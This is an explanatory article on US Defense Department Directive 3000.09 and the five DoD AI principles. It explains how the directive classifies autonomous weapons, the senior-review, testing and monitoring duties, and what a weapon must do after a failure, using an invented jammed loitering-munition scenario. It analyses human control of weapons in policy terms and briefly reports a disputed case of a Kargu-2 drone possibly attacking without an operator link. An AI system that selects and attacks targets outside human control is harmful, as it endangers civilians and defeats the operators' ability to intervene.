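# DoD Directive 3000.09 and the "governable" AI principle: what US military policy requires when an autonomous system fails

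## What are Directive 3000.09 and the five AI principles?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets policy for how the US Department of Defense develops, tests and uses weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence from their operators. The Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In February 2020, it adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to all military uses of AI, while the directive applies only to weapons, whether or not they contain AI.

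### A rule inside one department

A directive is an instruction from the Department's leadership to its own organisation, not a statute. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, "the 2023 text"), binds the Secretary's office, the military services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It does not cover the CIA, which is outside the Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists writing the same requirements into law among Congress's options.

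Directives also have time limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or the 2012 text, was set to expire in November 2022 unless the Department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current. The Department's press release for the new version, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gave these time limits as one reason for the update, along with changes in the Department and in the world. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another rewrite within 90 days, but no new text had become public by early December 2026.

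Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy official, led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. Its stated purpose was to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and they include unacceptable collateral damage. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations adds a strategic motive, the fear that an accident with an autonomous weapon might start or widen an unwanted conflict.

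In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre described the directive as a process for thinking through and reviewing such weapons that leaves open how much autonomy the United States should want in them. Even so, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants humans to stay in charge of lethal decisions, cited it in 2013 as the first public policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

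### How the directive sorts weapons

The sorting depends on who selects the target. How sophisticated the software is makes no difference.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone is a long-standing example. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours and listens for radio emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it flies to the source and attacks. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Harpy in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) to show that conventional software, without machine learning, can be enough for a high degree of autonomy.

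A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a small armed drone that can wait in the air before diving onto its target), fit this description. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the data link dropped. "Fire and forget" homing missiles are also semi-autonomous.

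An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the reissued directive, gives the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships as an example. The directive's glossary classes these weapons as autonomous, although many accounts place them halfway between the other two categories. Under that classification, a supervised weapon needs the same senior approval as an unsupervised one unless a listed exemption covers it.

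The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be unclear in practice. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A weapon that could be autonomous thus reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one. The 2023 version of the directive partly addresses this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for approval. But the test is still whether the Department intends the weapon to work that way, which an outsider cannot tell from the hardware.

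The glossary's example of a "specific target group" is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator therefore cannot turn a roaming weapon into a semi-autonomous one by telling it to attack any tank it meets. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the 2023 text does not make clear whether the operator has still selected the targets.

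### What lies outside the directive

Within the Department the policy reaches widely. It takes in lethal and non-lethal force, guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and armed drones that a pilot flies from a distance. Several things fall outside it altogether:

- cyber capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- munitions that have no guidance, or that an operator steers by hand through a wire or laser
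- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons.

The last item is new in the 2023 text, and it matters more now than when the Department wrote it. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone or missile and into the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They write that people still read the directive's definition as a description of the munition, and they want it to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets. Even then, a targeting program that only recommends targets to an officer would be hard to classify.

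### Verification, validation, test and evaluation

Every weapon within the directive's scope, autonomous or semi-autonomous, has to go through what engineers call verification and validation. Verification means checking that the system was built to its specification, and validation means checking that a system built to that specification does the job its users need. Suppose a specification requires a radar-hunting drone to ignore every signal that isn't in its library. Engineers verify the drone by feeding it thousands of signals and counting the mistakes. During validation, they may then find that hospitals in the region use equipment whose signal resembles one in the library, which makes the drone unfit for use there even though it meets its specification.

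Test and evaluation supplies much of the evidence. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still changing the design. Operational testing comes later and puts the weapon in realistic conditions, which for this policy include an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. The testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which appears only when a system's parts interact with each other and with a complicated environment. If developers change the system after its initial operational tests, they must test it again to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

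The 2012 directive said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version says they will "provide sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite set of trials can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in war.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that has no exemption needs the approval of three senior officials, twice.

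The reviewers make their first decision before formal development, when a programme leaves early design work and commits to engineering a product. They are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. They must verify seven things. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keep engagements within limits of time and place that match their intentions, and account for the risks to people and objects that are not targets. The reviewers also check safety and cybersecurity, the plans for testing, the plans for following the AI principles if the weapon uses AI, and a preliminary legal review.

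The second decision comes before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use. At this stage, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary. The review again covers seven points, but plans are no longer enough. Test results must show how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Training, doctrine and a monitoring regime must be in place, and the monitoring must detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could lead to failure. Lawyers must also have completed their review.

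The two stages of the procedure now cover fourteen points, up from eleven in the 2012 text. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. A working group of officials from across the Department, created in 2023, supports the reviewers and advises programme offices that are unsure whether they need a review.

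Research, experiments and early prototypes need no approval because they come before the first decision point. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the belief that they do need it is one of several myths that hold back work on autonomy by making people fear bureaucracy. A prototype loses the exemption when troops use it in operations, because the glossary counts that as fielding.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

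- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the weapons target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment, again against equipment only
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

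These weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, testing and law. They are exempt only from the extra approvals, and since 2023 Department guidance has had to require programmes to document why their weapons qualify for the exemption.

The list of weapons exempt from review has grown since 2012. Under the 2012 text, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it protected a crewed base from attack or was aboard a crewed platform. Scharre points out that people near the weapon could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text no longer requires people to be nearby, so the weapon may be networked to the base it protects but located away from it, or be aboard an uncrewed vessel. Scharre also notes that the exemption for crewed vehicles is limited to sudden or massed attacks, while the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is not. Operators must still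 be able to intervene, but in these cases they may have to do so through a communications link alone.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who takes part in the reviews may request a waiver. The 2012 text also allowed waivers, but not of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception. The change may be smaller than it looks, because another part of the 2023 text requires the military services to carry out legal reviews of these weapons, and the waiver does not cover that part.

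How much the procedure has been used is unclear. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the Department had tried to take a weapon through it. When a reporter asked about reviews under the new text the following year, the Department stayed quiet, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

This policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who selects or approves each target before the weapon fires, though both misconceptions are common.

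Senior officers have held the second belief. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy gave the Department no authority to take the human out of the loop. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar that April about lethal force against people. As Allen explained in the CSIS article, no such rule existed. Pelini's claim was the odder of the two because the policy expressly exempts many supervised defences against drones from the senior review. An unnamed Defense Department official repeated the error in June 2026, telling NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

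The directive does require appropriate human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can assess an area, decide that sending in an autonomous weapon is lawful and sensible, and then let it choose its targets there. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" loose, arguing in a 2018 paper that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations. The drawback is that nobody can point to a level that would clearly be too low.

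According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the Defense Department's strategy and policy commit to keeping a human in the loop only for the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Critics agree that it contains no ban, and object partly for that reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive makes offensive fully autonomous weapons conditional on approval, and the Department has not said publicly whether it has approved any. The text therefore does not quite support what Just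 Security takes to be the natural reading, that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon.

### The five principles

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that consulted industry, universities and the public for 15 months. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. In the wording of the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, slightly condensed, they come to this:

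- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the Department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists.
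- **Governable:** people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The five AI principles apply to "both combat and non-combat functions", so they cover both a missile and a program that predicts when a truck will need repair. For three years it was unclear how they related to the directive. The 2023 version resolved this by reprinting all five and requiring any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them.

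The two sets of rules therefore overlap without coinciding:

| System in US military use | Directive 3000.09 | Five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that recognises vehicles by machine learning | Applies | Apply |
| Radar-hunting drone with conventional software, like the Harpy | Applies | Apply only if its software counts as AI |
| Unarmed surveillance drone with AI image recognition | Does not apply | Apply |
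| AI tool for cyber operations | Does not apply | Apply |

The entry in the second row is uncertain because, as Allen noticed in 2022, the Department had no formal definition of an "AI-enabled" system. The glossary of the 2023 text does not contain one either.

### What "predictable failure" means

"Predictable failure" is an interpretive label, not a phrase from the directive or the principles. It describes something the two seem to require when read together: that people foresee failures, that the system or its operators detect them when they happen, and that they stay within bounds, so that the system stops or asks instead of acting wrongly.

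The directive defines "failure" broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function or any inability to perform as intended or designed. The cause can be a coding error, a jammed signal, an enemy decoy or a confused operator. Nobody can forecast every failure, but the weapon's behavior after one must be predictable. For example, a drone fails predictably if it loses track of its target, detects the loss and breaks off the attack as its designers planned. If it mistakes a bus for a tank and attacks without detecting the error, the failure is not predictable in this sense, even if testers knew the drone would make such a mistake about once in a thousand flights.

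## What does the directive require a weapon to do when something goes wrong?

If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator before it continues. This requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the 2023 directive, is the directive's only rule for what the weapon itself must do after something goes wrong. The other clauses about failures assign duties to the people who design, test, approve and maintain the weapon. The 2012 version also had a rule for weapons that lost contact with their operators, but the 2023 version has no equivalent.

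| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of failure | Glossary: broad list of causes | G.2: same causes, plus a sentence on "acceptable levels" |
| Stop or ask the operator | 4.a.(1)(b): time limit only | 1.2.a.(1)(b) and 4.1.c.(2): time, area and other limits |
| Status display and deactivation | 4.a.(3) | 1.2.a.(3) and 4.1.d.(5) |
| Lost communications | 4.c.(1): no new targets, for some semi-autonomous weapons | No equivalent |
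| Emergent behaviour | Enclosure 2, paragraph a | Section 3.a |
| New operating states | Enclosure 2, paragraph b | Section 3.c |
| Monitoring for changed conditions | No equivalent | 3.d and 4.1.d.(2) |
| Fast reprogramming | No equivalent | 3.b and 4.1.d.(3)(b) |

Suppose a brigade has a small loitering munition that hunts mobile air-defence radars. The commander sends it into an area 12 kilometres by 8, limits it to 40 minutes, and forbids attacks within 500 metres of a village near the eastern edge. The munition is autonomous because it picks its own targets, but an operator can watch over a radio link and cancel an attack. Its job is offensive, so no exemption applies, and it has passed both senior reviews. After 31 minutes it finds a radar truck and starts tracking it. The enemy then jams the radio link, and the truck drives towards the village.

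### What counts as a failure

Under the directive, a munition has failed as soon as its communications link drops, even if it is still flying well and has harmed nobody. The glossary of the 2023 text counts any degradation of intended function as a failure, and it lists "communications degradation" among the causes. It also lists malfunctions, coding errors, human error, and problems in how people and the system interact. Many of the other causes are enemy actions, including cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, decoys, and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). The list is open-ended, and its last entry is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

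The directive lists decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon can fail even when every component works to specification. If a munition attacks an inflatable dummy fitted with a radio transmitter, the programme office cannot excuse the result by pointing out that the software ran as written. The definition also covers failures that are only "perceived". An operator who wrongly thinks the munition has stopped responding might launch a second one at the same truck, and that mistake can do as much damage as a real fault.

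The list of causes has been this broad since the directive came out in November 2012. The available copy of the 2012 text includes amendments from 2017, which the Department describes as administrative, but the Federation of American Scientists quoted the same list a week after the directive's release.

A weapon can fail without causing harm or an unintended engagement, for example if the munition runs out of battery and drops into an empty field. The 2012 text usually applied its requirements to failures that could lead to unintended engagements or let unauthorised people take control of the weapon. The 2023 text mostly refers to failures in general and narrows the meaning in its glossary instead.

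The 2023 rewrite also changed "or" to "and" in the tests that senior reviewers apply. In 2012 they had to check that the design minimised "the probability or consequences" of failures. Read literally, that would let through a weapon that rarely failed but did terrible damage when it did. Reviewers must now look at both probability and consequences. Other paragraphs of the 2012 text already used "and", which suggests that the drafters had always meant both.

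### "Acceptable levels"

The 2023 glossary's new definition of minimising failure is reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so designing the munition to abandon every attack would not count as minimising failure.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, identifies this sentence as new, and the 2012 glossary has no equivalent. Scharre's explanation is that the Department does not expect zero failures. In one sense, the sentence only states explicitly what the older text must have assumed, since any weapon that fires carries some risk of hitting the wrong thing.

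The glossary's standard measures success by unintended engagements, so a munition's harmless crashes do not count against it, even if they happen on every third flight. The standard also mentions both safety and the mission without ranking them. If testers found that the munition could meet its mission only by attacking trucks it had identified with modest certainty, they could not use the glossary to decide which should take priority. The directive attaches no number to "acceptable", so senior reviewers decide what qualifies, or ordinary acquisition officials do when a weapon is exempt from senior review.

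Human Rights Watch has a different objection to the sentence, which concerns the policy rather than the drafting. It argues that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or that targets people. It wants both kinds of weapon prohibited, but the glossary shows that the Department has chosen to manage their risks.

### Stop, or ask the operator

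In 2012 the stop-or-ask rule applied only when a weapon ran out of time. The 2023 text also covers geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography. Human Rights Watch, which criticises much of the rewrite, welcomes the added limits. In a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) described the directive's procedures as keeping weapons within geographic limits and allowing for their termination. He feared that the quick revision ordered by the White House in June 2026 could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if it cut testing short or curtailed human judgment.

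In the invented case, the rule works as its drafters presumably hoped. The ban on attacks near the village is an operational constraint. Once the truck comes within 500 metres of the houses, the munition can no longer complete the attack within its limits, so it must stop or ask its operator. Because the enemy is jamming the link, it cannot ask and must stop.

The 2023 wording supports that conclusion more firmly than the 2012 wording did. The 2012 rule required a weapon to "seek" operator input before continuing, so a determined lawyer could argue that a munition complied if it sent a request, received no reply and attacked anyway. The 2023 rule requires the weapon to "obtain" that input, which rules out this argument when the weapon is jammed. Scharre's commentary does not mention the change, but it may be the most useful one in the paragraph for a weapon that has lost its link.

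Scharre is right that the directive requires limits, but it sets no maximum and leaves their size to commanders and operators. A commander could intend the weapon to search 5,000 square kilometres over two days, as long as that fitted the weapon's design, testing and approval.

The directive also doesn't specify how a weapon should stop. The munition might climb and circle until the link returns, fly to a recovery point, or disarm itself and ditch in a field. Each option has dangers, and designers may choose among them. They may also choose whether the weapon stops or asks the operator for input, since the directive gives neither priority.

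The glossary also does not define "engagement". If the 40 minutes run out while the munition is still searching, there may be no engagement to terminate. Any attack it then began would fall outside the time limit, but the directive does not expressly require it to stop searching.

The rule has two larger gaps. The first is that it applies only when a weapon cannot meet its limits, and losing the radio link does not automatically count as such a failure. Suppose the truck had stopped in open country, well away from the village, with nine minutes left. The munition could then finish the attack within every limit the commander had set. Because it is autonomous, it would need no further input, and the rule would let it strike even though nobody could call it back. To prevent this, the commander would have to make a working link a condition of the mission.

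The rule also depends on what the weapon can measure. If the enemy sends false satellite navigation signals, the munition may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is 2 kilometres outside. The definition of failure covers this because it lists spoofing as a cause. But the munition's instruments show that it is within its limits, so nothing prompts it to stop.

Formally, the stop-or-ask rule is one of several outcomes for which testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence". The programme office must therefore provide evidence that the weapon will stop or ask. Senior reviewers check this before formal development, under paragraph 4.1.c.(2), when much of the weapon may still be a design. Their checklist for fielding has no matching item. At that stage they review test results on general performance and reliability, which should reveal a munition that exceeds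 its limits, provided that someone designed a test to provoke that failure. The 2012 checklists divided the checks between the two reviews in the same way.

### What the operator sees and can switch off

Before the jamming starts, the operator depends on the munition's interface. Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. To be understandable, the 2023 text adds, an interface could, for example, show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. An operator who thinks the munition will wait for permission, when it will in fact attack unless someone cancels, may not cancel in time.

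The 2012 version called for "traceable" feedback, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent" feedback. "Traceable" suggests a record that someone can follow back afterwards, and "transparent" suggests a display that is clear at the time, though the Department may have intended no difference. A related paragraph, 1.2.a.(2)(c), now calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre connects this addition to the spread of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks whose decisions are often hard to explain. After a bad strike, investigators would want to know what in the camera image made the munition classify a vehicle as a radar truck.

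Operators must be able to deactivate "system functions". They could, for instance, switch off the munition's target selection and leave it flying. The directive requires a clear procedure for this, but does not guarantee that the command will arrive or that the operator will have enough time to send it.

For operator-supervised weapons, the glossary also requires that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure". A lost link is such a failure, and it prevents operators from intervening. On a strict reading, designers of a supervised weapon must therefore provide some way to handle jamming, such as a second channel or an automatic abort. On a looser reading, operators need to be able to intervene only when the equipment works, but then the words about failure would have almost no effect.

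### When the radio link drops

Under paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they could not choose new targets if communications degraded or failed. They could then engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

Under the 2012 rule, a semi-autonomous version of the munition may continue its attack after jamming cuts its link, but only against a target the operator has already selected. If the operator chose one particular radar truck before the jamming began, the munition may still hit it. If that truck disappears into a barn, the munition may not attack another one parked nearby.

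The rule did not apply to autonomous weapons or to semi-autonomous weapons on crewed aircraft. It may not have applied to loitering munitions either, because the paragraph lists platforms and munitions separately and a loitering munition has features of both.

Drones now routinely lose contact with their operators in war, which is the situation the 2012 rule dealt with. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The quadcopters could then adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, pick out and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. If they attacked only within the groups that operators had chosen, they behaved as the 2012 rule would have required of an American equivalent. The Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone is a more disputed case.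 Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, a description STM rejects.

The Department's removal of the lost-communications rule changes less than it appears to. Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of the 2023 text instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone deliberately programmed to find its own targets when jammed would have lost its exemption in 2012 for breaking that rule, and since 2023 it loses the exemption because it has an autonomous mode. Both versions of the directive allow such a drone if senior officials approve it.

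The difference matters when the drone behaves that way unintentionally. Suppose a software fault makes a semi-autonomous drone resume searching after it loses contact, and it attacks a truck that no operator chose. The 2012 text included a design requirement that flatly prohibited this behaviour, and the drone would plainly have violated it. The 2023 text has no such prohibition and covers the event only through general provisions. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous, since the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended to" do. Its behaviour is treated as a failure, and the Department has a duty to reduce the resulting unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

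The stop-or-ask rule partly replaces the old paragraph. If the drone's mission was to attack one chosen truck, that choice is arguably an operational constraint, so a drone that can no longer find the truck must stop or ask. The old paragraph covered this case without needing that argument. Engineers also lose a requirement that was unusually easy to test. They could cut the link, put an unselected target in front of the weapon, and see whether it attacked.

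Neither Scharre's annotations nor the Human Rights Watch review discusses the deletion. Scharre comments only on the sentence that replaced it.

The lack of a rule for lost communications may matter most for the supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 directive had no such rule for them either, but it required senior review, where an official could have asked about jamming. The 2023 directive exempts these weapons from that review. They are still subject to the glossary's requirement that operators be able to intervene even after a failure, and to any checks that ordinary acquisition officials decide to make.

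### Testing for behaviour that nobody predicted

Testing weapons one at a time can miss the emergent behaviour that section 3 of the 2023 directive requires testers to analyse. Suppose the brigade launches six of the munitions together, each programmed to leave a target alone if another munition is closer to it. With good radio contact, they divide the targets among themselves. Under jamming, their position reports arrive several seconds late, and two of them keep turning away from the same truck until their batteries run down. Testing either munition alone would not have revealed this problem.

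Testers cannot write a test for a behaviour they have not thought of, but they can vary the conditions widely, in simulation and on the range, and investigate anything odd. The 2012 text linked emergent behaviour to the effects of "complex operational environments" on the weapon. The 2023 version omits that explanation, so the analysis can more easily cover behaviour that arises when several weapons or software components interact, even in simple surroundings.

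The 2023 text also applies these testing rules regardless of how the Department buys the weapon or whether the Secretary's office oversees its testing. Scharre notes that this closes a possible loophole, because some acquisition routes involve the Secretary's office very little. For weapons with AI, section 3 also requires testers to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This check covers only what the requirements specify, so a recogniser that fails in snow could still pass if they don't include snow.

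The retesting rules borrow two ideas from systems engineering. An operating state is a value, or set of values, that describes the weapon's status, such as searching or attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. A simple one for the munition might look like this:

| Current state | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
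| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | – |

Much of the safety comes from the entries marked "No". The munition cannot go from searching to attacking without first tracking a target, and it cannot begin another attack after aborting.

Now suppose that engineers add a "reacquire" state, so that a munition that loses its target during the final dive can climb and look again. The munition, which could previously leave an attack only by aborting, can now return to tracking and attack again, possibly against a different truck. Under paragraph 3.c, testing after the change must identify the new state, which then gets its own tests. The whole weapon may also have to repeat operational testing because the matrix has changed.

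The Department loosened this part of the rules somewhat in 2023. The 2012 text required regression tests, which rerun earlier checks to find out whether a software change has broken something that used to work. It required tests of every new or revised state, and left only the retesting of the whole weapon to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The 2023 text calls for the "best-available" methods instead. Scharre considers this flexibility important because the technology moves so fast. But the new version also puts the tests of individual states under the heading "As directed by the DOT&E". This could mean that the director decides only how to test a new state, which would change little, or that the director also decides whether to test it, which would make a fixed requirement optional.

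The matrix also suits some kinds of software better than others. If engineers retrain the munition's image recogniser on new photographs, every entry in the matrix stays the same, but the munition may track vehicles it would previously have ignored. The rules about new states would not apply to this change, so the programme would have to rely on the broader duty in paragraph 3.c to test any further change appropriately.

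### Monitoring and correcting a weapon in service

Paragraph 4.1.d.(2) of the 2023 text requires a monitoring regime before fielding because a weapon that passed its tests can become unsafe without any change to the weapon itself. The munition's environment changes if the first snow of winter covers the radar trucks. The images reaching the recogniser change if the enemy begins to mount its radars on civilian delivery trucks, and the use changes if another brigade starts sending the munition after command posts.

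Monitoring is a job for people and organisations, who follow a whole fleet over weeks or months. The clause does not require the weapon itself to detect problems during a flight. If a munition encountered a radar on a delivery truck for the first time, the monitoring would help only if somebody had already noticed that the enemy was putting radars there and acted on it.

Paragraph 3.d applies a narrower duty to every weapon in the directive's scope, including those exempt from senior review. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes to its design or operational environment that call for more testing. The paragraph does not require the service to watch for changes in data inputs or use. A semi-autonomous drone with a learned image recogniser may depend on its data as heavily as an autonomous one, so the narrower duty is hard to justify on engineering grounds. Scharre treats the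 new monitoring duties as a response to the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail when the system or its surroundings change.

Under paragraph 4.1.d.(3)(b), reviewers need proof before a weapon is fielded that problems can be corrected quickly. Section 3.b requires a similar test specifically for AI, to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. The 2012 version of the directive contained neither requirement.

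Such a test can show that the process for fixing faults works, but it cannot prove that engineers will quickly fix a fault nobody has met. Testers might plant a known error in the munition's software, then measure how long the programme takes to diagnose it, retrain the recogniser and install the new version on every munition in the brigade. The directive sets no deadline, but a month would be far too slow for a weapon that keeps attacking delivery trucks, and the brigade would presumably stop using it in the meantime.

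The retesting rules also make it harder to correct software quickly. A correction counts as a change, so the corrected software needs new tests and, if it falls outside the original approval, another senior review. A quick correction is therefore most realistic when it is small or when the programme has prepared automated tests in advance.

The 2023 text requires programmes to collect system data after initial operational testing, as the testing director decides. This is harder with a loitering munition, because a successful attack destroys the munition and its onboard records. There may be little to collect unless it sends images and status reports before impact. Jamming can block those reports, so there may be the least evidence about the flights most likely to go wrong.

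### Did the rewrite weaken the rules?

Officials presented the 2023 update as largely a continuation of the old policy. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and said in a separate Breaking Defense report that both the original and revised versions require two reviews. Garamone (2023) wrote in the Department's own article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive "maintains the requirement" for commanders and operators to act with appropriate care.

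Scharre also finds the review process largely unchanged, along with the core definition of an autonomous weapon and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Scharre's annotations repeatedly mark the clauses on geographic limits, monitoring and reprogramming as new. The case for continuity is therefore much stronger on who must approve a weapon and what counts as autonomous than on failure, where the Department added new duties and deleted one.

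Human Rights Watch agrees that the basic policy did not change radically, but considers several of the wording changes harmful. It raised some of them with an unnamed Pentagon official at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, and its review reports the official's replies.

One change replaced "shall", which Human Rights Watch reads as the language of legal obligation, with "will". The official said this was not an intentional change of meaning but followed the Department's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall". The older text supports the official's account. Its stop-or-ask rule was already introduced by "will ensure", so replacing "shall" elsewhere did not weaken that rule.

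The revised directive also dropped "human" from "human operator", but the operator must still be a person. Human Rights Watch records the change and notes that the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Scharre makes the same point, joking that nobody need worry about "bots controlling bots". The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, so "human" was already redundant.

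The replacement of "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" is more serious. Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase, which did not appear in the 2012 text. It worries that a programme could treat a weapon as robust because the weapon had completed the required tests. Some protection remains, because section 3 still opens by saying that the purpose of testing is "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and reviewers must verify specific points about the weapon. Whether they would reject a weapon that completed every test but performed poorly depends on what they consider sufficient.

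Human Rights Watch also objects to the removal of the word "control". In 2012 the Department wanted weapons robust enough to avoid "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 robustness clause omits that phrase, and the directive refers elsewhere to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". According to the official, the Department made the change for technical accuracy and because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers physically stopping a weapon as well as deciding to stop it, and it notes that the United States has repeatedly opposed the word in international talks. The new phrase is arguably broader on security against hackers, since an enemy who blinds the munition's camera has interfered with it without taking control of it. The objection is stronger as a point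 about diplomacy, because many countries want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control".

The definition of an unintended engagement also changed, which affects the purpose of the whole directive. In 2012 it meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. Now it means force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch argues that the policy has narrowed from preventing unintended harm to preventing attacks on unintended targets, and might no longer guard against damage to civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the Department had meant to broaden the definition.

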